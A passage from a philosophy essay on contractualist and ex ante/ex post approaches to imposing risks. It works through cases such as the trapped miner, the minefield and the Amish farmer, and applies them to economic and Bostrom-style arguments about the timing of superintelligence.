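Everybody's prospects are better if he shoots at the last box, so Frick's view implies that you should let the person in it die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make this difference. He also thinks Frick's view allows, without acknowledgment, just the kind of aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid, since one person dies to spare many people a much smaller harm.

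Whom you should protect depends on how many hostages are in the thicker boxes. With 15, every hostage has better prospects if you protect the last box. With 20, the prospects are equal, and with more than 20 you must sacrifice the person in the last box. A utilitarian gets the same threshold by adding up the disfigurements, because 20 losses of 0.5 equal one loss of 10.

Frick describes his approach as counting the numbers without aggregating. When more people are in the thicker boxes, each hostage has a smaller chance of being in the last one, and each has a reason of their own to care about that. This answers the charge of hidden aggregation well because each step concerns what is good for one person. If the hostages could vote before anyone learned their position, they would all vote the same way. But Rüger's more basic complaint is that somebody is already in the last box. For that person,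 9.62 reflects only our ignorance, and a contractualist who cares what we can say to each individual should find this troubling.

A related problem is whether to find out who would lose out. Frick considers a very expensive test that could identify the children whom a vaccine won't help. He thinks we may skip the test because there are limits to what anyone can expect us to spend on it, which suggests that we should run it if it is cheap. But if we can produce only one vaccine for everybody, identifying these children would oblige us to choose the partial vaccine and cut every child's expected well-being from 9.99 to 8. Every parent would then have reason to hope that we don't run the test. Hazards rarely pose this problem. If a cheap test identifies the 100 people whom a product would kill, the manufacturer can usually warn them or refuse to sell it to them, which improves everyone's prospects.

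#### The trapped miner

Frick accepts that identified people sometimes have priority. In one of his cases, which Rüger discusses, a miner called Jones will die unless we pay for a costly rescue. The same money would reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones's complaint against certain death is stronger than any other miner's complaint about two percentage points of risk.

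However, the comparison stays the same when more miners are at risk. With 1,000 others, we would expect to lose twenty lives by rescuing Jones, and Frick concedes that his theory then goes too far. He would let the much greater loss of life count as a separate reason, outside contractualism. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds a similar limit in public health, where the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose saw a tension between saving the greatest number of people and helping those most at risk. John thinks *ex ante* contractualism captures our judgements in many such cases, but perhaps not in all.

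This concession is probably right, since twenty deaths are a lot to accept for a principle. But Rüger objects that a theory loses much of its value if its supporters can turn to utilitarianism whenever they dislike the theory's answers. The concession also doesn't help with the hostages, because the total there favours letting the person in the last box die too. Once totals can override Jones's claim to a rescue, Frick has to explain why a large enough total could not also override a known victim's complaint against a product. He could appeal to the difference between killing and failing to rescue, or say that only lives, not conveniences, may count in this way, but neither answer follows from looking at people's prospects.

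### The farmer under the flight path

Despite these problems, *ex ante* contractualism gives a fairly convincing defence of activities that improve everybody's prospects. But some people know in advance that an activity worsens their own prospects. Fried calls this general difficulty the "Amish problem". An Amish farmer, whose religious community avoids much modern technology, might live under a flight path and never fly, yet an aircraft could crash onto the farm. For the sake of argument, suppose the farmer also gets no indirect benefits from aviation, such as medicines delivered by air.

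The farmer is a net loser *ex ante*, so nobody can defend the flights as being in the farmer's own interest. But that alone doesn't justify a ban, because a contractualist must also consider complaints against banning flights. Suppose the farmer's risk of being killed by a falling aircraft is 1 in 10 million a year, and that death would deprive the farmer of forty years of life. Each year of flights then reduces the farmer's life expectancy by about two minutes. Someone who could no longer visit distant relatives would lose much more. The traveller's complaint is stronger than the farmer's even when we compare only the two of them, so the farmer probably can't reasonably reject a principle that permits flying.

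In the shifted-risk version, the same comparison favors the outsiders. Each of the 10,000 outsiders loses an expected 146 days, while each beneficiary gains five hours. The outsider's complaint is about 700 times as strong, even if there are a billion beneficiaries. The activity is therefore wrong unless the beneficiaries compensate or protect the outsiders. We can conclude this without knowing which outsiders will die, because every one of them can already object.

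This protection weakens if the manufacturer spreads the danger more thinly. If the activity endangers ten million outsiders instead of 10,000, with the same 100 expected deaths, each outsider loses about three and a half hours, which is less than the five hours each beneficiary would lose under a ban. If those are the only two options, the strongest complaint is against the ban, and the activity may go ahead even though every outsider loses on balance. McCarthy's condition that somebody must gain more than the right-holder loses left a similar gap. Requiring compensation could narrow this gap. If each beneficiary gave up the equivalent of an hour and three quarters to an outsider, nobody would have a complaint larger than that.

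Defenders of risky activities can also appeal to a general freedom to take risks, like the exchange of "normal" risks that Charles Fried proposed. The farmer drives a buggy on public roads and burns fields that border other people's land, and farming would be impossible if nobody were allowed to endanger anyone else. The farmer therefore has good reason to want a principle that allows people to impose small risks if they take proper care, and that principle also covers aircraft.

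Scanlon's use of generic reasons gives this reply some support. James mentions a family, the Joneses, who are so fortunate that they are unlikely ever to need help. When we choose a principle of mutual aid, we ignore their good luck and consider how important it is for anyone to get help if they need it. Perhaps we should likewise ignore the farmer's decision never to fly.

But if we ignore too many facts about a person, we lose what made this view different from cost-benefit analysis. If we describe the farmer only as a typical member of society, with average chances of flying and of dying in a crash, then a defender needs only a favourable total. Barbara Fried makes a similar criticism of Rahul Kumar, another contractualist, who would let people appeal only to how a principle affects an average person's chances. To preserve the objection in the shifted-risk version, we have to count the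 fact that someone lives near the hazard, and it is hard to see why that should count if never flying doesn't.

It may be better to count both facts and ask whether the exchange of risks is roughly fair. A buggy and an airliner are not equally dangerous, but if each imposes only a tiny risk, the farmer gives up little and keeps an important freedom. Letting people impose 1 in 100 risks of death would be a very different exchange. Someone exposed to ten projects like the shifted-risk one would have almost a 10% chance of dying and would have to benefit from roughly 7,000 others to break even, and the 10,000 outsiders can expect no such benefits.

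## Judging a risk by what happens to its victims

On the *ex ante* view, the farmer under the flight path has the same tiny complaint about aviation whether or not an aircraft ever hits the farm. *Ex post* contractualists object that this overlooks the person who is killed, who loses decades of life rather than two minutes of life expectancy. They argue that if we can foresee that falling aircraft will kill somebody, a principle that permits flying must be justifiable to that person, whoever it turns out to be. Scanlon held this view but later gave it up, and Sophia Reibetanz, Michael Otsuka, Sune Holm and Korbinian Rüger have defended versions of it.

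### The mine in the field

The best-known argument for the view is Reibetanz's minefield, where you must either go out and catch pneumonia or stay in bed and let the mine injure one of the 100 labourers. If pneumonia counts as 1 and the injury as 10, the strongest complaints are:

| Standpoint | Against staying in bed | Against clearing the mine |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows who will be injured | Each labourer: 10 × 1/100 = 0.1 | You: 1 |
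| After the mine has gone off | The injured labourer: 10 | You: 1 |

If we judge the risk beforehand, you may stay in bed, but if we judge it afterwards, you had to clear the mine. If there were 1,000 labourers, each would have a complaint beforehand of only 0.01, although the mine would do exactly the same damage.

As Suikkanen explains it, Reibetanz judges a risk by what happens to its victims because we already know that somebody will be injured and how badly. The only thing we don't know is who, and that is ethically irrelevant. If learning the person's name wouldn't give us a new reason to help, not knowing it can't be a reason to discount the injury. This argument is persuasive in the mine case, because "It was only a 1 in 100 risk to you" would be a poor excuse from someone who knew that the mine was going to injure one of the labourers.

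Rüger proposes a general rule of minimising the expected strongest complaint. For each option, we find the strongest complaint that anyone would have in each possible outcome, multiply it by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. We may choose the option with the lowest total.

In the shared-risk version of the running example, the product will kill about 100 of its users. Since at least one death is almost certain, the expected strongest complaint against the product is about forty years of life, while the strongest complaint against a ban is still five hours. The rule therefore forbids the product, just as it would if everyone knew the victims' names. But it permits the all-or-nothing version, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all ten million users. The expected strongest complaint is then forty years times 1/100,000, or about three and a half hours, which is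 less than the five-hour complaint against a ban.

### A ban on almost everything

Taken strictly, the *ex post* view forbids driving, flying and mass vaccination, because each foreseeably kills some people, and most people who had to do without it would lose much less than a life.

It can even forbid a risk to two people that it allows for each of them alone. If only one person uses the shared-risk product, the expected complaint against it is three and a half hours, less than the five-hour complaint against a ban, so the sale may go ahead. With two users, the chance that at least one dies is about 2 in 100,000, and the expected strongest complaint doubles to seven hours. The complaint against a ban stays at five, so neither may have the product, even though both have better prospects with it and the two may never meet.

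Steuwer makes a similar objection with the example of a pollutant that will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities treat the water. The treatment gives each of 40 million people an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death. It has a 63% chance of killing somebody in the state, but only about a 1% chance of killing somebody in Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 residents. An *ex post* contractualist may therefore have to forbid the state government to treat the water while allowing each county to do so separately, although each person's risk is the same either way.

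Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, limits the view to foreseeable harms. A future victim then has a full-strength complaint only if somebody is almost certain to suffer the harm. That helps the two users. But the chance of at least one death reaches 63% with 100,000 users and 99% with about 460,000, so a manufacturer would have to stop selling a product once it had enough users, even though the risk to each buyer hadn't changed. The threshold also doesn't help with cars or airlines, which have millions of users.

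### Deciding as one would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue for judging outcomes without relying on contractualism. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives them both the same medicine. She has two to choose from. On a scale where perfect sight is worth 1, the results are:

| Medicine | If Adam is the lucky one | If Bill is the lucky one | Each child's expected utility |
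|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unequal | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

Each child has an even chance of being the lucky one, so both have better prospects with the unequal medicine. But suppose Teresa would choose the equal medicine if she knew which child would lose out, because she cares more about helping the worse-off child than about the larger total. She would make the same choice whichever child it was, and she can work this out in advance, so she should choose the equal medicine now. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve regard it as a requirement of rationality that if you know you would rank two options the same way whatever the full facts turned out to be, you should already rank them that way.

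The argument also makes it less reassuring that we did what was best for each child given what we knew. A guardian who knew all the facts would be a better guardian, and if each of the two children had one, one of those guardians would object to the unequal medicine.

If only Adam needed treatment, full information could favour either medicine, so Teresa couldn't use the principle to choose between them. This is a good reply to Frick's argument from Clara, the single vaccine patient, because we can predict that full information would reveal a child who loses when many children are at risk, but not when only one is.

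Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply the argument, with some caution, to breast cancer screening. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits. A doctor acting for one patient has good reason to follow that advice. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think officials who are also responsible for distributive justice shouldn't treat a slight improvement in everyone's prospects as decisive when another policy would prevent many early deaths.

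Anyone who would ban the shared-risk product after seeing a list of the victims now seems committed to banning it before seeing the list. (A utilitarian would permit it either way.) Strictly, the principle doesn't apply, because there is a chance, though less than 1 in 10⁴³, that nobody will die, and everyone would permit the product if they knew that. It would be strange if so remote a possibility determined whether the principle applied. But a defender who extends the principle to cases where full information would *almost* certainly favour a ban has to weigh probabilities, and can no longer appeal to such a simple requirement of rationality.

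### Whose complaint is it?

Steuwer doubts that an *ex post* complaint always belongs to someone. In the roulette version of Otsuka's comet case, a spin of the wheel would determine which Californian dies. The government can prevent the spin, but Bob Johnson will lose a leg if it does. Bob may reasonably ask for whose sake he lost it. Nobody can tell him, because the wheel never spins and there is no fact about whom it would have killed. "The Californian who would have died" refers to a different person for each place the ball might have landed.

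This is a serious problem for a theory about what we can justify to each person. Scanlon's individualist restriction rules out the natural reply that preventing a death that is certain to happen is reason enough, even if it is no particular person's reason.

On Steuwer's own view, people have a full-strength complaint only if they are already doomed when we act, even if nobody can identify them. This permits ordinary traffic, construction and aviation, because nothing in the history of the people and objects involved determines who will die. Steuwer argues that who dies can be a matter of chance in this sense even if physics determines the path of every particle. The shared-risk product is also permissible if its deaths are random in this way. If the deaths result from an undetected genetic trait, the people who have the trait can reject the product.

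Steuwer supports the distinction between doomed and merely unlucky people with a story from Anatol Rapoport, who couldn't vouch for its truth. At a wartime air base, only one bomber pilot in four survived their missions. The base rejected a plan under which half the pilots would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would have lived. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if no pilot knew which planes were short of fuel. That is harder to accept, since without the plan three-quarters of the pilots die rather than half.

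The distinction also gives an odd answer in the minefield case. If the labourers already have their own plots, the one whose plot contains the mine is doomed, and you must clear the mine. If they choose at random where to dig as they go along, nobody is doomed yet, and you apparently don't have to clear it.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, works within the *ex post* view but denies that equal expected deaths always call for equal treatment. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at someone, or destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Zameska thinks you must destroy the box, because we owe justification to actual people and the box may be empty. The same reasoning seems to favour destroying a box that has a one in six chance of containing a hundred people.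 Zameska treats this as a general problem with refusing to add up claims. But contractualists who let numbers break ties could otherwise spare the box that may hold a hundred people, and Zameska's priority for the person we know exists makes that harder.

### Counting the risk as well as the harm

Suikkanen tries to avoid the prohibitions by giving people a second ground for complaint. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object to the danger. If it does fire, Smith has two complaints, one about the shot and one about the danger. Contractualists may add these together because they belong to the same person.

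In Frick's vaccination case, a child who dies from the risky vaccine can object to dying and to having faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. A child who gets the partial vaccine can object to having a paralysed leg and to having faced certain paralysis. If facing a serious risk is a weighty enough burden, the second child's complaints are stronger together, and we should choose the risky vaccine, as Frick thinks.

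Suikkanen treats Frick's trapped miner similarly. When 100 other miners are at risk, the trapped miner would have an additional complaint if people who had assured him of their help left him to die, and this favours rescuing him. When a million others are at risk, a general policy of spending everything on rescues would expose each of them to serious danger throughout their lives, which favours prevention.

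Treating the certainty of paralysis as a further burden looks like counting the paralysis twice. Suikkanen also accepts that we can adjust the weight of risks to match whichever verdicts we find plausible. This protects the view from counterexamples, but then we can't use it to decide which verdicts are right.

No plausible weight seems to permit the shared-risk product if each user simply gains five hours. A victim loses forty years after living with a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing them. Under a ban, each user loses five hours and was certain to lose them. To permit the product, we would have to treat that certainty as nearly as bad as losing forty years, which is absurd.

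The product might still be permissible if its benefit is that it saves lives. Suikkanen, citing Holm, responds to the worry about aviation by saying that such activities also save lives and prevent other serious burdens. Suppose the product gives each user a 1 in 70,000 chance of escaping a death that would cost them forty years. That chance is worth about five hours of life per user on average, and across ten million users the product saves about 143 people. Those 143 would have complaints against a ban as strong as the complaints of the 100 people the product kills. An *ex post* contractualist who decides between equally strong complaints by counting them can then permit the product.

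### Small risks run again and again

Whether a death is foreseeable depends partly on how many risks we consider together. Lazar starts with the example of driving to the shop for popcorn and chocolate, which is permissible despite a small chance of killing someone. If that chance is 1 in 100 million, a billion such trips will kill about ten people.

Lazar wants to preserve three judgements. The first is that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of headaches. The second is that, in a single choice, preventing enough headaches can matter more than preventing a small enough risk of death. The third is that it is permissible to keep running such risks, even knowing that some will eventually end in death. The first judgement is hard to defend if we consider only people's prospects, because small risks accumulate into deaths, and the third is hard to defend if we consider only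 the victims. Lazar argues that we can keep all three by considering both, which would plausibly allow a shared-risk product that people use on many separate occasions.

Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, would use different models for different kinds of case. Sometimes everyone's claims favour the same choice when we act, because anyone who might later have a conflicting claim has a duty to waive it for the sake of others. Walen would judge those cases by people's prospects. It is a lot to ask someone who loses forty years to waive a complaint so that other people can have five hours, so shared risk may not be one of those cases, even though the product improves everyone's prospects.

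Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, rejects the most popular versions of both views. Suppose we can prevent either one certain death or a 1 in 100,000 chance that ten million people die together. Preventing the second would prevent 100 expected deaths. But both views favour preventing the single death, because each of the ten million has only a tiny complaint beforehand, and the strongest complaint afterwards is just as tiny once we discount it by its probability. Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent the small risk to many people instead.

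### What we owe to the unlucky

Compensation can make the *ex post* view much less restrictive. Endörfer describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm when debris falls from an aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten will be injured this way. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. The air passengers could pay $500,000 to each injured person, or fifty cents to everyone at risk. Either scheme costs about $5 million and gives each person the same expected payment.

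People who care only about the expected payment would prefer a dollar each in advance to the first scheme. Endörfer objects that it would be callous to tell Jeb afterwards that this dollar was all anyone owed him.

*Ex ante* contractualists can reply that prospects depend on well-being, not money. Fifty cents does almost nothing for a healthy farmer, while $500,000 restores an injured one, so the people at risk have good reason to want the money to go to the injured. Endörfer answers a similar point about risk aversion by suggesting that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000 each, would still persuade them. This would cost $100 billion, but under the individualist restriction no one can object to the total.

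Contributors can still object to their own shares. If there are a hundred million passengers, each contributor would pay $1,000 for the advance payments but five cents for the payments to injured people. So *ex ante* contractualists can often explain why Jeb should get the $500,000, but their explanation is that paying injured people is a cheap way to improve everyone's prospects. If advance payments became the cheaper way to do this, they would have no reason of this kind to give Jeb anything more after the accident.

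They might add that we all have a duty to help injured people when doing so burdens us little. Endörfer replies that if this duty is generous enough to make up for a lost arm, *ex post* contractualists can rely on it too, and can then permit flying, but that if it covers little more than a trip to hospital, Jeb ends up far worse off than he needs to be.

The *ex post* explanation is simpler. If Jeb is not compensated, he has the strongest complaint, and it rules out flying. Full compensation removes his complaint, and the strongest remaining complaint is that of a traveller who would lose out under a ban. Flying is therefore permissible *because* the injured will receive compensation, and they are entitled to it even though nobody has acted wrongly.

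Being able to compensate victims doesn't make every injury permissible. It would be wrong to aim a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at someone's legs and pull the trigger, however much the shooter paid afterwards, because people can object to that treatment itself. The people who pay the compensation can also reject a scheme that costs them too much, and Endörfer expects the *ex post* view to favour a ban in that case.

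### When the victim dies

No payment makes up for death. Nozick's suggestion that people sell their claims while they are alive doesn't solve this problem, because it gives everyone at risk the same small sum in advance, which is *ex ante* compensation again.

Endörfer permits some lethal activities when banning them would also cost lives. If letting ambulances speed will kill one person and save two, the complaints of the person killed and one of the patients balance, and the other patient's complaint breaks the tie. Ambulances may not, however, run red lights to deliver medicine for a cold. The case for letting ambulances speed relies on the tie-breaking argument, so it is open to the same dispute about whether that argument implicitly adds up claims.

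Where only smaller benefits are at stake, Endörfer largely accepts the prohibitions. Perhaps airlines shouldn't fly over residential areas, and governments shouldn't set speed limits that will almost certainly lead to deaths. These prohibitions are more reasonable than they sound when an easy precaution is available, such as moving a flight path. But no speed limit that leaves cars useful will prevent every death, and it is hard to believe that driving is wrong unless someone's life depends on the trip.

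A ban on the shared-risk product also seems hard to justify, since everyone who might die from it had good reason to want it. The *ex post* view is more convincing when the risk falls on outsiders, who gain nothing from the product. Under the *ex ante* comparison, a manufacturer may impose 100 expected deaths on outsiders if it spreads the danger over ten million of them instead of 10,000. On the *ex post* view, spreading the danger makes no difference, because about 100 outsiders will still lose forty years of life each.

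## Whether the case for AI abundance depends on adding people's gains

In the running example, each user has so far gained the equivalent of five hours of life. Developers of advanced AI hope for far more. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects a "country of geniuses in a data center". In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström summarises the hopeful side of Amodei's vision as a century of scientific progress in a decade. Amodei also describes many ways the technology could go terribly wrong, the worst of which would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades.

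Someone who believes this forecast could use it in three arguments for taking the risk:

- The income argument: AI will make a great many people somewhat richer.
- The cures argument: AI will save people who would otherwise die of disease.
- The prospects argument: each person can expect a longer or better life with AI than without it, even allowing for the danger.

The separateness objection affects the three "abundance" arguments very differently. The income argument is the most vulnerable because it may weigh many people's modest gains against other people's lives. The cures argument weighs lives against lives. The prospects argument, if it is true of everybody, doesn't weigh anyone's gains against anyone else's losses.

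### Making many people richer

Some economists make the income argument by adding up people's welfare. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a comparison of total social welfare with and without transformative AI should ideally inform the decision to develop it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) builds a model of this kind to study how long a society should keep using AI if it makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but each year of use carries a 1% risk of killing everybody. Jones says he made up the risk to illustrate the trade-off.

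Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing something worth that much is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% that AI adds, so running AI for another year is worthwhile. But as people get richer, they value their lives more highly compared with further consumption, and they should stop running AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

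When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should continue for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times as rich and would have run a one in three risk of extinction. On a more cautious assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start on either assumption.

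Under the cautious assumption, a person's well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is their consumption as a multiple of today's American average. The average American therefore has a well-being of 6, and unlimited wealth would raise it to 7. So they should accept at most a one in seven risk of death in exchange for unlimited wealth. Jones's fuller model also includes the 2% annual growth they would have had anyway, which halves the limit to about 7%.

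Jones adds up the well-being of the whole population, but the number of people cancels out of his answer. Everyone gets the same growth and runs the same risk, so the total improves exactly when each person's prospects do. In this form, the income argument is an argument about each person's prospects, so the separateness objection doesn't apply.

It can apply once people start from different positions. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble with their lives for higher living standards. To see how much this matters, take his cautious formula and offer three people unlimited wealth in return for a 10% risk of death:

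| Current consumption | Well-being now | Expected well-being with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 5 | 6.3 | +1.3 |
| The average | 6 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
| Twice the average | 6.5 | 6.3 | −0.2 |

The total rises from 17.5 to 18.9, but the richest person is worse off *ex ante*, so a defender has to appeal to what other people gain. That appeal might well succeed, since the poorest person gains much more than the richest loses, and a contractualist can compare that gain with that loss without adding up different people's gains.

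AI would be much harder to defend if some countries got the growth and others suffered the deaths. That would be the shifted-risk version again, and the defence would depend entirely on adding up the gains. If the growth only made comfortable people slightly more comfortable, the relevance test would exclude their gains, no matter how many people benefited.

### Saving lives with cures

Jones finds that people should accept a much higher risk if AI also lengthens their lives. In his fuller model, under the cautious assumption, a society should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% annual growth. If AI also halved the yearly death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit would be 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, and as Jones puts it, they are in the same units as the risk.

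For the same reason, the separateness objection is much weaker against the cures argument. Someone dying of cancer has as much at stake as someone whom AI might kill. Suppose AI would save 200,000 cancer patients and kill 100,000 other people. None of these claims is too small to count, and anyone who decides between equal claims by counting them will find the patients' side stronger. Taurek would reject this method, but most of his critics would accept it. A better objection is that killing 100,000 people is worse than failing to save 200,000, but that doesn't follow from the separateness of persons.

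Comparing people one at a time can even favour the option that kills far more people, as in Frick's trapped miner case. Suppose a single patient will lose 40 years of life unless developers build a system that gives each of eight billion other people a 1% risk of death. Before anyone knows who will die, the patient has by far the strongest complaint, although we would expect 80 million people to die. A critic of AI who rejects all adding up of people's losses can't object that so many would die.

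The argument also depends on what would happen without the dangerous programme. If a slower and safer programme would find the same cure five years later, hurrying saves only the people who would die of the disease during those five years. There may be many of them, but a defender who credits the dangerous programme with every life the cure will ever save is mostly counting people the safer programme would also save.

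### The surgery analogy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives a detailed version of the prospects argument. Superintelligence is, roughly, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom compares building it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the one other writers have made to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. With it, they might die on the operating table, but if it succeeds, they will have many more years in better health. Bostrom argues that we are all in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will follow within decades.

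His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that keeps everyone as safe from death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

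(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. Nobody has to add different people's gains together to reach this figure. One person with 40 years left could do the whole calculation on their own behalf, and the answer would be the same if nobody else existed.

The threshold is so high because the assumed benefit is so large. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom also considers a launch that raises life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. The highest acceptable risk is then 33%, or 67% if life afterwards would also be twice as good. He also recognises that people may value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once.

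More elaborate models include the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year reduces it to 18%, but about 2.5% of people die in the meantime. For the average person these effects nearly cancel out, and the best wait in Bostrom's model is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is about nine years, by which time the risk is still about 19%. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests developing the capability quickly and then, in many scenarios, pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

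Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive, and leaves future generations for another analysis. He also says that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. Nobody has full control over the timing, and a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban.

### Where the average hides losers

If the benefit is a life expectancy of 1,400 years, almost everyone's interests align. Someone with 80 years left gains life expectancy at any risk of death below 94%, and someone with five years left gains at any risk below 99.6%. Conflicts between people become more serious when the benefit is smaller.

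Suppose success would add 20 years to every life and failure, which has probability x, would kill everyone. There are equal numbers of young people, who have 60 years left, and old people, who have five. The young break even when (1 − x) × 80 = 60, which is a risk of 25%. The old break even when (1 − x) × 25 = 5, which is a risk of 80%.

| Choice | Expected years, young | Expected years, old | Average |
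|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 60 | 5 | 32.5 |
| Launch now at a 30% risk | 56 | 17.5 | 36.75 |
| Launch now at a 10% risk | 72 | 22.5 | 47.25 |
| Wait ten years, then launch at a 2% risk | 78.6 | 5 | 41.8 |

At a 30% risk, average life expectancy rises by more than four years, although every young person's falls by four. A surgeon could not honestly recommend this operation to a young patient. The average rises because it adds the old people's gains to the young people's losses, which is easy to miss when only the average is given.

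At a 10% risk, everybody does better than if nobody ever launched the technology. But if ten years of research could reduce the risk to 2%, the young would do better still by waiting, while the old would be dead by then. The fact that each person gains compared with a permanent ban therefore doesn't prove that launching now is in each person's interest.

The same conflict arises in Bostrom's example, where the risk from launching is 20% now and 18% next year. Launching now gives everyone an 80% chance of reaching the new era. If everyone waits a year, the chance rises to almost 82% for a healthy 20-year-old but falls to about 74% for someone with a 10% chance of dying during the year. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than people who are safe and comfortable.

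A contractualist who compares individual complaints might sometimes side with the old. At a 30% risk, a launch would cost each young person four expected years, whereas a permanent ban would cost each old person twelve and a half. But suppose the risk is 50% and there are ten old people for every young one. A launch then raises average life expectancy from 10 years to 15, although each young person loses 20 expected years and each old person gains only seven and a half. The young have the strongest individual complaint, and only the number of old people favours the launch. Scanlon's original theory would protect the young, but limited aggregation might not, because another seven and a half years of life is a large benefit and could pass the relevance test.

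All of this assumes everyone who survives will share the benefits. Bostrom mentions that people in the leading country might gain more than others, but sets that question aside. Suppose one person in ten gets 1,400 years and the rest keep their 40. The average after a successful launch is 176 years, so launching raises the average at any risk below 77%. If nobody can predict who will get the treatment, each person's prospects also improve. But if everyone knows the treatment will go to the citizens of a few rich countries, any risk would leave nine people out of ten worse off.

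Bostrom also thinks that giving extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off favours an earlier launch, because such people often have the least to lose, and the old and sick can't wait for a safer one. But who is worse off can depend on whether we compare the years people have left or their whole lives. A 20-year-old who will die at 80 has more years left than an 80-year-old who will die at 85, but will have a shorter life overall.

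Bostrom denies that having already lived longer gives someone a weaker claim to more life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it. He also rejects the view that living far beyond about seventy adds little to a life, which would favour the young and a much later launch of superintelligence. He suspects that much of this view's appeal comes from the illness and loneliness of old age today, which superintelligence might remove.

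These are reasonable arguments, but giving priority to the worse off still involves adding up gains and losses across people. Suppose the old people's years count double in the example with equal numbers of young and old people. At a 45% risk, each young person loses 16 years and each old person gains less than nine, yet the weighted total favours launching. A young person could still object that this trades their life for somebody else's.

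### What critics have objected

Häggström had admired Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing extinction risk, and found the paper shocking. He objects that the restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause". He argues that readers will take away the message that humanity should hurry, and if anyone complains, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Commenters on the forum version made similar criticisms. One pointed out that Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this depends on a controversial moral view.

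Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the perspective as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that studying one part at a time is useful. He conceded that people might well quote the paper misleadingly. The restriction is less of a problem for the question of separateness, since many people who raise that objection want to know what we could say to the individuals whose lives are at risk. But because of the restriction, a favourable result wouldn't settle whether anyone should build the technology.

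The critics also object that Bostrom measures length and quality of life rather than what people want. Häggström suspects that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. A forum commenter adds that people want their children to be happy, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they can understand.

Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He thought AI might help people understand the world better. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis.

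This complaint seems more damaging than the one about future generations. The prospects argument works without adding up people's gains only if each person has reason to regard the gain as a gain for *them*. Someone who sincerely wants only a normal lifespan gets little from the other 1,360 years, much as the Amish farmer gets little from aviation. If such people make up a tenth of the population, a defender has to argue that everyone else's gains outweigh their losses.

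Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected *fraction* of people who die. On the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than a plan certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The reader found such a plan horrible and concluded that something must be wrong with the original gamble.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing randomly chosen people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that random selection would give people equal chances but very unequal outcomes.

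The point about outcomes is a good one, but it supports the *ex post* view that a good prospect may not be enough for the people who die. The comparison with letting technology advance is less convincing. It may suit a government that declines to ban AI, but a company that launches a system it believes could kill everyone plays a much more active role.

### One operation on everybody

A surgeon needs each patient's permission to operate, even if the operation would improve every patient's prospects. A patient with heart disease may refuse a bypass that would probably extend their life, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs them. A patient who consents risks only their own life, because no other patient dies if the operation fails.

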